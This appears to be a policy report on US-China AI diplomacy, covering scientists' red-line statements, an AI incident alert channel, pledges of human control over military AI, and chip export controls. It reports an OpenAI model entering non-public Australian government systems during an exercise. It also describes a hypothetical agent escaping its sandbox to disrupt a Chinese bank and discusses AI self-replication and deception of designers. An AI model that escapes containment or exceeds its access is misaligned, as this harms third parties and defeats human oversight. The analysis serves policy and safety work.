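### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing started a dialogue on AI and national security in October 2019. John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American side. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, led the Chinese side.

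In a December 2020 essay in the magazine Noema, Fu and Allen described discussions about whether certain targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI. They also wanted the two countries to work on international norms for such weapons. The two governments had no official talks on the subject at the time and did not begin them until more than three years later.

The group also produced a glossary of AI terms in 2024. Military terms can mislead even careful translators. If one side understands an "autonomous" weapon as one that chooses its own targets, and the other as one that nobody can switch off, they can agree to ban autonomous weapons while meaning different things.

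### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists and governance experts, mainly from China and Western countries, to discuss how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Four computer scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. Each meeting ends with a public statement that participants sign as individuals.

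| Meeting | Main proposals |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | Compulsory registration of models above a certain capability; at least a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements on emergency preparedness; an international body linking national safety authorities; research on verification |
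| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers before deployment; red lines that outsiders can verify |

The Beijing statement is the most specific. Its signatories wanted to prevent AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval, gaining undue power, helping people build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks on their own, or deceiving their designers about any of this. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Fu Ying and Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu.

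Such a red line is useful only if someone can tell when a system is close to it. For example, a developer would have to test whether a model can copy itself to another server, and stop before the model does so outside the laboratory. The signatories left most of those tests for later work and had no power to make any company run them.

### How much influence can be shown?

The closest match between an unofficial text and a government one dates from the spring of 2024. In March, the scientists in Beijing wrote that no system should copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". In May, the ministers at the AI summit in Seoul listed AI that replicates and adapts "without explicit human approval or permission" among the possible severe risks. The timing and the similar wording suggest that the scientists' text influenced the ministers' text.

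But the ministers' text may resemble the March statement for another reason. American and British researchers had been testing models for self-replication since 2023, and Bengio was leading the scientific review that the governments at Bletchley had supported. The same small community was advising ministers and attending the dialogues, so the phrase could have reached Seoul in several ways. Chinese scientists had signed the March statement, but China did not endorse the ministers' text.

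The dialogue may also have encouraged Zhipu to make the Seoul safety commitments, which it did two months after its chief executive signed the Beijing statement. But Zhipu then missed the deadline for its safety framework, so signing had less effect on its conduct than on its public position.

There is weaker evidence that unofficial talks influenced the agreement Biden and Xi announced in Lima in November 2024 to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Scholars in these talks had long discussed the danger of AI in nuclear command, but the Biden administration had already committed in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a human in the loop for such decisions. The talks may have helped Chinese officials become comfortable with the idea, but the published record does not show this.

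Similar statements can also wrongly suggest that one speaker borrowed from another. Roytburg noticed that Xi's remark in Washington about human control closely resembled what Bengio and others had told the UN Security Council a day earlier. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative had included almost the same sentence in 2023, so he had no need to borrow it. At the same Security Council meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a global alert system for AI. Bessent had proposed his own version to He Lifeng three days before.

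To show that the dialogues influenced the two governments, historians would need drafts, memos or testimony from officials who changed their minds. Such evidence usually appears years later, if at all. Participants did raise several ideas before the two governments adopted similar ones, and the dialogues gave Chinese and American experts practice in discussing them.

### Topics that rivals can discuss safely

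Critics of cooperation worry that safety research can help a rival build better AI. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product and military tool. Several studies have therefore tried to identify which subjects competitors can safely share.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines the risks of cooperating on particular kinds of research. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities in general, help the rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to do harm, such as planting a flaw in shared software. The paper considers these risks in four areas: verification, shared protocols, common infrastructure, and evaluations (tests of what a model can do).

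Verification and shared protocols were found to be the most suitable areas for cooperation. A protocol might set out what a company should do when it discovers that a model has escaped its controls, or whom a government should notify. Both sides can write such instructions without revealing how they train their models. Verification research aims to develop ways to confirm that the other side is keeping its promises, which benefits both sides if they make any. This research is less safe when it requires access to the other side's data centres.

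Evaluations are more sensitive. A good test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon must include dangerous questions and a way to recognise correct answers. Its results also reveal how capable the model is and which safeguards fail. By this reasoning, the incident channel is one of the easier subjects for Washington and Beijing, while the comparison of testing methods that Bessent hoped for needs more care. Officials could compare how thoroughly they test, and who decides whether a model passes, without exchanging the questions.

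Another way to find topics is to look for concerns the two countries already share. *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 40 government and company documents in their original languages and finds considerable overlap on the reliability of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms. These would be uncontroversial subjects for a first meeting. A weakness of this method is that two governments can use the same word for different aims. For Chinese regulators, for example, a safe chatbot must also avoid forbidden political content.

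The two approaches can lead to different agendas. Reliability appears in both countries' documents, but research that makes AI more reliable is also commercially valuable, so companies have reason to keep the best of it secret. Emergency procedures are less prominent in company documents, but companies would lose little by sharing them. A useful agenda would need subjects that appear in both countries' documents and can be shared with little loss.

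*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which more than 100 participants from 11 countries helped to develop, gives a commercial reason for rivals to cooperate on safety. Competing aircraft makers share safety information because a crash can frighten passengers away from all of them. AI developers have a similar interest in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against the whole industry. The comparison applies better to accidents than to deliberate military use, where one country may see the other's loss as its own gain.

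The nuclear arms race offers a closer precedent. In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the electronic locks they were fitting to nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised use. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who examined this and later cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), found that simple safety technologies are easier to share because one side can explain the basic idea and let the other build its own version. More complex ones require specialists to work together closely, which exposes more secrets and requires more trust. AI safety includes both kinds. An official can easily explain why a company should be able to shut down a model that copies itself, but showing another country's engineers how to make the shutdown work could mean giving them access to the system.

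## The incident alert channel and the pledges of human control

The US-China dialogue has produced three plans: a channel for alerts about AI incidents, an exchange on how to test models before release, and an understanding that humans stay involved in major military decisions. Both governments announced the channel in writing. The other two are known mainly from remarks by Bessent. Neither government has announced that any of the three is in operation.

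### What the two governments agreed to build

Each government's account of the September summit covered the channel in one sentence. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House described a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", and the Chinese government described one for "AI incidents". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) used a third wording, "AI-related incidents".

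These differences could affect which events are reported. "AI incident" suggests that a model did something wrong, whereas "AI-related incident" could also cover a criminal using a chatbot to write malicious software. An American official who takes "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced models might not report the failure of an older one.

Bessent has since said that alerts would cover serious incidents involving the sender's own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he said in his speech on 10 November that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". An alert would therefore mainly serve to stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

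Before the New York talks, American officials wanted a broader arrangement in which the two countries would cooperate on monitoring cyberattacks directed by AI. A source told Reuters that they had also floated asking AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information about such attacks (*US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks*, 2026). The channel announced in September connects governments, and neither side's sentence about it gives the companies a role.

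### The incidents behind it

AI incidents had already happened by the time the negotiators met in New York. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. CBS News linked its report on the channel to a story about six more OpenAI incidents involving unexpected or concerning behaviour. Coverage of the planned talks also named Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models for others to download.

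The Australian case shows why an alert could be useful. Engineers who find an unknown program inside a government server cannot easily tell whether a foreign intelligence service sent it or a company lost control of a test. Australia is an American ally and could expect an honest answer. China would have much more reason to suspect an attack if it found such a program on one of its servers.

### The steps of an alert

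An alert has to pass through several steps, and a gap in any of them can stop it. The table lists the decisions each step requires and what the two governments have made public about them.

| Step | What the governments must decide | What they have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Who has to tell the government about an incident, and how soon | Nothing |
| Threshold | Which incidents are serious enough to report | Only that they must be "serious"; Bessent's September proposal covered national security events |
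| Sender | Which office writes the alert, and who approves it | Only that it comes from a government |
| Receiver | Which office answers, including at night | Only that it goes to the other government |
| Authentication | How the receiver knows that the alert is genuine | Nothing |
| Reply | How soon the receiver answers, and what it does next | Nothing |
| Protection of secrets | What the sender may leave out, and how the receiver may use the rest | Nothing |

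The developer is usually the first to detect an incident, because it can see what its model is doing and the government cannot. Domestic law then determines how soon officials find out, and a hotline between capitals adds little if the sending government learns of the incident two weeks later. A 2025 California law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 give operators of critical infrastructure one hour to report a serious cyber incident.

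If the threshold for sending an alert is low, officials will receive so many alerts about minor faults that they may overlook an important one, but if it is high, the sender can persuade itself that an embarrassing incident does not qualify. One solution is to list in advance examples of incidents that require an alert even when the cause is still unknown, such as a model copying itself to outside servers or disrupting a power grid.

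Authentication matters more than it did for older hotlines because AI can now imitate an official's voice convincingly. A phone call from someone who sounded like a deputy secretary would be poor evidence of who was calling. Written messages on a dedicated encrypted line, using keys that diplomats had exchanged in person, would be much harder to fake.

### A hypothetical case: a bank in Guangzhou

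Suppose an American company is training an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, to find and repair software faults. The agent gets out of its test environment through a badly configured connection and reaches the payment system of a bank in Guangzhou, China. It tries out a repair there, which stops card payments for several million customers.

The bank would notice the intrusion within minutes and report it within the hour to the authorities, who would see that it came from American servers and might suspect American intelligence. In California, the company's engineers might notice strange traffic the next morning and need most of the day to work out what their agent had done. China would therefore know about the damage long before the United States knew the cause.

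At that point it would help if China could use the channel to ask whether the program was American. Bessent has described the channel as a way for a government to report incidents involving its own models, and neither side has said whether governments may also use it to ask questions. If it works only when the responsible side reports first, the two governments would lose hours in a case like this one.

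Once the company understood what had happened, it would have to decide whom to call. The Treasury leads the dialogue, but a technology company would more naturally call the FBI or the Commerce Department. American officials would then have to judge whether a few hours of failed card payments in another country counted as serious. They might well think it did not, while officials in Beijing were treating it as an attack on the financial system.

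If the alert did go out, the channel could prevent a lot of harm. A short message could explain that the program came from a company's test and that the company had shut it down, and could list the internet addresses it had used. China's engineers could block those addresses at once, and its leaders would have a reason not to retaliate. But the message would have to reach whoever was considering retaliation, and He Lifeng, who leads the dialogue for China, has a staff that works on trade and finance.

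The alert could still stall because an intelligence service that had attacked the bank would have good reason to send the same story. China would want proof, ideally the full record of the agent's actions, but that record would reveal how the agent broke in, and American banks might have the same weakness. The United States might ask for the bank's records, which would show Chinese defences. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria for alerts and responses, one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

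The case becomes harder if the agent runs on an open model that anyone can download. A criminal group in a third country could use a Chinese model to disrupt a bank in Chicago. The developer in Hangzhou could not see this happen, because the model would be running on other people's computers. The two governments have not settled whether such an attack would count as an incident involving a Chinese model, or whether China would have anything to report.

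### How the US-Soviet line worked

Berkowitz noted that some people had likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". That line used teleprinters, which print typed messages sent from far away, and was never a telephone. The United States and the Soviet Union set it up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which an important letter from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had taken about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. Each side wrote in its own language, which reduced the risk of misunderstanding and gave leaders time to think. Each also supplied encryption tapes through its embassy, and the operators tested the line every hour.

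The Washington-Moscow hotline was first used seriously during the Six-Day War of 1967, when the US and Soviet leaders exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship by mistake, President Johnson told Moscow that the US Navy aircraft flying towards the ship were only going to investigate. Soviet officers could have mistaken those flights for American intervention in the war. Bessent wants an AI alert to serve a very similar purpose.

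The United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on which accidents to report until 1971. In a separate agreement that year, they promised to notify each other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" in which a nuclear weapon might detonate and create a risk of nuclear war, and of signs of interference with their missile warning systems. The country that owned the weapon had to do everything it could to make it harmless. The AI channel has no published equivalent of this agreement. A reporting threshold for AI incidents is also harder to define, because a possible nuclear detonation is rare and obvious, while AI models fail in small ways every day.

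In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in both capitals. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) contrasts this agreement with the vaguer promises of 2026. Staff at the centers worked day and night and exchanged routine notices, such as those about missile tests, in fixed formats. Routine traffic keeps people in practice and shows, before an emergency, that the line works.

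The United States and Russia extended this link to cyber incidents in 2013. The Obama administration used it in October 2016 to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. Russia received the warning but continued to deny any interference.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China have had a direct line between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. Both have worked much better in calm periods than in crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which Washington said was a mistake, President Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin, who did not speak to him for about a week. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, the American ambassador spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority.

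In August 2022, China suspended several military dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In February 2023, the United States shot down a Chinese balloon over the Atlantic, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, had said in 2021 that when Washington used the hotline, it rang for hours in an empty room.

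The main problems in these cases were political rather than technical. Chinese officials generally cannot speak for their government in a crisis until the top leadership has decided on a position. Silence can also express anger or put pressure on the other side. Some Chinese strategists object to hotlines in principle, comparing them to seat belts for a reckless driver because they make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China.

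Crisis calls between the American and Chinese militaries have sometimes worked. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. The Chinese general took both calls, which required him only to listen to a reassurance, not to negotiate or admit fault.

An AI channel may have better prospects than the military lines because a company's runaway program, unlike a surveillance flight, is not a deliberate act. A Chinese official could therefore accept an explanation without appearing to tolerate American pressure. But if a major incident happened during a crisis over Taiwan, the channel would face the same delays as every other line. The two governments could reduce these delays by agreeing in advance to let duty officers acknowledge alerts and ask technical questions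 without political approval. Regular test messages would take almost no effort and would show whether anyone was monitoring the channel.

### Comparing how models are tested

According to EconoTimes, China's public summary of the dialogue did not include the comparison of testing methods that Bessent expected. Neither government has published any results, and until one does, the comparison remains an American expectation rather than a joint programme.

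The two countries test for different things. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has tested frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers. It concentrates on national security risks, such as whether a model can help someone break into computers or make biological weapons. China requires companies to assess chatbots and other generative AI services before offering them to the public. A 2024 technical standard requires them to prepare at least 2,000 test questions, many about political and other forbidden content, and to show that at least 90 per cent of sampled answers are acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions it should not answer.

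By comparing such procedures, American officials could learn how China enforces a test that every public service must pass, and Chinese officials could learn how American testers measure hacking skills. EconoTimes reported that Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting by sharing limited, nonsensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hold back even that.

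Comparing testing procedures would bring only a modest benefit at first, because it does not make anyone test more strictly. But it could become important for the incident channel. If both sides measured models' hacking ability in roughly the same way, they could use the results to define which models' incidents are serious enough to report.

### From nuclear weapons to "major military actions"

In Lima, Biden and Xi made the first US-China pledge about human control of military AI. The Shenzhen understanding, as Bessent describes it, covers far more military activity, but the written evidence for it is much weaker.

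| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" |
| Scope | The use of nuclear weapons | "Major" actions, without a definition |
| Human role | Control of the decision | Involvement |
| American source | Written White House statement | Television interview with the Treasury secretary |
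| Chinese source | Official account with the same pledge | Xi's general call for human control of AI |

The Lima statement is narrow but fairly clear, since using a nuclear weapon is a distinct event and control means that a person decides. It does not cover what happens before the decision. An AI system could analyse radar data, report an incoming attack and recommend a response, and a president with ten minutes to decide might simply follow it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the report to be false. The Lima wording would allow a country to replace an officer in Petrov's role with software, as long as a person still gave the order to launch.

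Bessent gave several versions of the newer understanding in the same interview, according to AsiaOne. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then limited the ban on autonomy to major actions. Later he said that no major operation should be "launched without a human being involved". Taken literally, the first version would restrict the automatic guns that both navies use to defend their ships, which can fire at incoming missiles faster than a person could react. Neither country is likely to have accepted that restriction, so the narrower versions are more plausible.

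China has not confirmed any of them. In Xinhua's report from Shenzhen, Xi called for human control of AI but did not commit China to it or mention armed forces. China repeated the nuclear pledge in its own account in 2024, so its silence about the 2026 pledge is less likely to be routine. The presidents may well have discussed the subject as Bessent described, but China can still say that it promised nothing.

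On the same day, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that repeated the 1985 sentence that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". According to the list of subjects in EconoTimes' *Xi, Putin and Trump Hold First Trilateral Summit, Issue Peace Declaration* (2026), the declaration did not cover AI, so Russia did not use it to join the Lima pledge. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, in which officials could raise AI in warning systems. They gave no time frame for it, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

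### What counts as human involvement

Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The degree of human control depends on when in an operation the human acts. A person could approve each target before a weapon fires, or watch the system and stop it if something goes wrong. A commander could also order an attack in the morning and let software choose the targets for the rest of the day. All three arrangements involve a human at the launch of the operation, so they would all satisfy Bessent's last version.

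Human control can be weak even when an officer approves every target. An officer who has to review 500 targets in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each. People who work with a system that is usually right also tend to stop checking it carefully. A stricter agreement would have to cover how much time the officer has, what evidence the officer sees and whether rejecting a target carries a penalty.

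Both governments could support Bessent's words without cancelling any weapons, because each already has language that allows a loose reading of them. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but officials deliberately chose not to require a human decision for every shot. China told other governments in 2018 that an unacceptable autonomous weapon was one that, among other things, nobody could stop once it had started, so a weapon with an off switch would not count as unacceptable.

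### How anyone would notice a breach

A missile that software launched by itself looks the same on radar as one that an officer launched. The evidence of which occurred is in computer records and orders that armed forces keep secret, and a government accused of a breach could alter them before releasing them. Technical checks might one day make such records more trustworthy, but neither the Lima statement nor Bessent's account includes any.

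For now, evidence that a country had broken its pledge would have to come from spies, leaks or investigations after something had gone wrong. An unusually fast reaction, such as dozens of drones changing targets within a second of each other, could raise suspicion, but a person might have approved the whole plan beforehand. The United States is more likely to be caught than China, because Congress, journalists and former officers can expose what its armed forces do. Chinese negotiators may see that as a small advantage, while American negotiators may see it as a reason to demand checks before accepting stricter rules.

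Both governments have a reason to keep the nuclear pledge even without verification, since neither leader would want to lose control of his nuclear weapons. That reason is weaker for conventional weapons. A navy that waits for human approval could lose a battle against one that does not, and each side may assume that the other will stop waiting once a war begins.

In peacetime, the most likely sign of a breach of the pledges would be an accident, such as a drone firing on a foreign ship without orders. The incident channel would be an obvious place to report it, but neither government has said whether the channel covers military systems.

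## AI chip export controls in the US-China negotiations

The AI dialogue led by Bessent and He Lifeng does not cover export controls, but the two governments bargained over chips before it began and kept changing their chip rules afterwards. Between April 2025 and November 2026, the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China, allowed them again, offered the more powerful H200, and then restricted the foreign data centres from which Chinese companies rent chips. China discouraged its companies from buying the chips that Washington had cleared for export.

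### How a chip control works

US controls on chip exports are based partly on total processing performance (TPP), which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The H200 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same for those. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more has needed a licence for export to China. Weaker chips also need one if their performance per square millimetre is high enough, because a buyer could otherwise combine many of them into a powerful system.

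BIS reviews the exporter's licence application with other departments. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale on its merits. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the performance threshold.

Officials also consider the end user. The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and other organisations that need a licence for American goods that others can buy freely. Since November 2023, any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China has also needed a licence for AI chips, even for a site in another country, a requirement BIS repeated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company could not buy H200s for its own data centre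 in Malaysia without a licence, but until November 2026 it could rent them from a Malaysian data centre.

Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. American law still covers them, because the controls extend to foreign products made with American technology.

A company that exports without a licence risks a civil fine of up to twice the value of the sale, and BIS can bar it from dealing in American goods. Each deliberate violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million. These penalties work best against people and companies with something to lose in the United States. A reseller in Southeast Asia that exists only on paper can close after one shipment and reopen under another name.

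### Each new limit, and each new chip

The United States first imposed broad controls on AI chips for China in October 2022. They applied to chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. In October 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the test for link speed and introduced one based on total processing performance (TPP), which covered both chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of about 2,370. In December 2024, the Biden administration added controls on the fast memory that AI chips need.

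*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this expansion as progressive but "in fits and starts". Reversals became more frequent in 2025.

### The H20: stopped, then allowed

The H20 was below the published threshold for export controls, so the Trump administration restricted its export by letter. On 9 April 2025, officials told Nvidia that the chip now needed an export licence because of its memory and link speeds, and because it might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use.

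In July, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences after all. American officials gave conflicting accounts of why. In June, Bessent had told senators that the United States was not exchanging chips for rare earths. A month later, Lutnick said that the H20 was part of the deal on rare-earth magnets, and Bessent himself called it a "negotiating chip" that the United States had used in talks in Geneva and London. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also lobbied Trump in person. The talks probably contributed to the decision, but no published text contains such an exchange.

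In August, Trump said that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. The legal basis was doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging fees for licence applications. By late 2025, the government had not published a regulation to implement the arrangement.

The 15 per cent share of H20 revenue was also worth very little, about $7.5 million in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s that quarter, after the licences had arrived, compared with about $4.6 billion in the quarter in which the ban began.

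### The H200 offer

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the United States would receive 25 per cent. He said he had informed Xi, and that Xi had responded positively. The offer came more than a month after their October summit and was not part of its published results.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that put the offer into effect in January, moved some chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (how fast it reads from and writes to its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, just below the limit. Nvidia's B200 and B300 exceed both limits.

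The exporter must also show that American customers can still get enough of the chip. It may send China no more than half the volume it sells in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they go to China. The testing also gave the government a way to collect its share, because chips from Taiwan have to enter the United States to be tested. In January Trump imposed a 25 per cent import tariff on a narrow class of chips that includes the H200. An import tariff avoids the constitutional ban on export taxes.

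In the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so a Chinese company had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in Shanghai than for one it owned in Kuala Lumpur.

The table compares the two chips with Nvidia's B300 and with Rubin, its most advanced design, which the company planned to ship from the second half of 2026. The figures are rounded.

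| Chip | Trillion 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | Position for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,400 | 4.0 | Licences promised since July 2025 |
| H200 | 989 | 15,800 | 4.8 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
| B300 | 2,500 | 60,000 | 8.0 | Presumption of denial |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 140,000 | 22 | Presumption of denial |

Rubin's TPP is almost nine times the H200's, but Rubin is only about four times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic. Much of the improvement in newer chips comes from using 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many models and for some training. The H20 is also more useful than its TPP suggests, because a chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory when a model answers users, and the H20's memory is nearly as fast as the H200's.

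### How many H200s reached China?

In January 2026, Reuters reported that Beijing had allowed ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to buy more than 400,000 H200s. That would be enough to train ten trillion-parameter models at once, each in about three months. But each sale needs both Chinese import approval and an American export licence. Nvidia said in February that Washington had licensed small amounts and that the company had earned no revenue from them. In April, Lutnick said that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to Chinese companies.

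Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026) mentions reports in November that Northwestern Polytechnical University had acquired several H200s despite the export controls. The university does military research and has long been on the Entity List. Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she was not aware of the case.

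### Why Beijing discouraged purchases

China also limited sales for its own reasons. After the CAC summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in July 2025, Chinese officials asked companies to justify orders for the H20 and to avoid it in government work. In September, the CAC told large technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for the Chinese market. Later that autumn, officials told state-funded data centres not to use foreign AI chips. In January 2026, customs officers said the H200 could not enter the country, but within weeks the government approved the first purchases.

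Most of these instructions are known from news reports that cite anonymous sources. China did not publish a general ban, so it could make exceptions and change course without repealing anything. The H20 sales figures support the reports, since demand is unlikely to have fallen from billions of dollars to $50 million without official pressure.

Security was not China's only reason for limiting purchases of Nvidia chips. It also wanted orders to go to Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, which need the revenue to pay for better designs. But Chinese AI developers want the faster chips now, and a complete ban would hurt them, so the government compromised by approving some purchases while steering public money towards domestic chips. This approach also weakened Washington's bargaining position, because access to the H200 is a poor concession if China can refuse it. Lutnick had made it easier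 for China to refuse in July 2025, when he said that the United States was selling China only its fourth-best chip, to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

### What the Busan truce covered

Trump and Xi agreed on their trade truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China would suspend the controls on rare earths it had announced that month and drop its investigations of American chip companies. It would also issue general licences for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, so that buyers would not need approval for each shipment. The United States would cut tariffs and suspend its affiliates rule for a year. The White House listed no change to the licensing of AI chips. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had not discussed Blackwell,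 the chip generation that includes the B200 and B300.

BIS had issued the affiliates rule in September 2025 to stop companies on the Entity List from buying American goods through unlisted subsidiaries. The rule automatically covered any company in which listed companies together held at least 50 per cent (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If two listed companies each owned 30 per cent of a third, that company would need licences too. The rule could have restricted thousands of Chinese companies at once, including many that had nothing to do with AI.

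China responded on 9 October with its broadest rare-earth controls so far. The clearest exchange in the truce involved those controls. The United States suspended the affiliates rule in return for China delaying them, according to the law firm Wiley's *United States and China Negotiate One Year Trade Deal*.

### Rare earths as China's lever

China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, it had already shown how much pressure this could create when it began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and the magnets made from them. Within weeks, car factories in the United States and Europe ran short of magnets and some stopped production.

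The October controls were aimed more directly at the chip industry. They would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China had copied the American method of controlling foreign products according to what went into them. Chinese officials would have examined applications case by case if the metals were for making advanced chips or for AI research with possible military uses. Machines that make chips contain rare-earth magnets, so the controls could have delayed chip production in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States.

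This pressure works quickly because new refineries take years to build. It may weaken if China uses it often, since shortages lead other governments to pay for mines and refineries elsewhere. American chip controls have a similar weakness because they give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei.

### A two-month extension

The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, the day before Trump and Xi met in Washington, Bessent announced that it would continue until 10 January 2027. ChinaTechNews' *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) quotes him as saying the two sides wanted to see "if we could do a bigger deal" instead of a series of smaller ones. He did not promise to finish one by the new deadline. He also said China was buying the promised soybeans but was behind on other farm goods.

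The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that Beijing welcomed the extension and that the two sides would discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion worth of goods. *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that on 9 November the two sides formalised the arrangement and China extended its pause on the rare-earth controls by two months.

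A legal notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, suspended the affiliates rule only until 9 November 2026. A political agreement could not extend the suspension without a new notice from BIS.

The original truce lasted a year, and the extension only two months. A short extension keeps pressure on both sides to negotiate, but it is too short for a company to plan a factory. Every two months, China can also threaten a new shortage and the United States can threaten Chinese subsidiaries.

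### Closing the rental route

A week after the two sides formalised the extension, BIS announced its rule on remote access. Renting chips had been legal because of how the bureau defined an export. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese developer could send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model there and download it without any chip crossing a border.

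The new rule mostly leaves that definition in place and regulates the chip's use instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The requirement also applies if the centre's customers are from Macau or the other places under American arms embargoes, including Russia and Iran. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by ignoring obvious warning signs.

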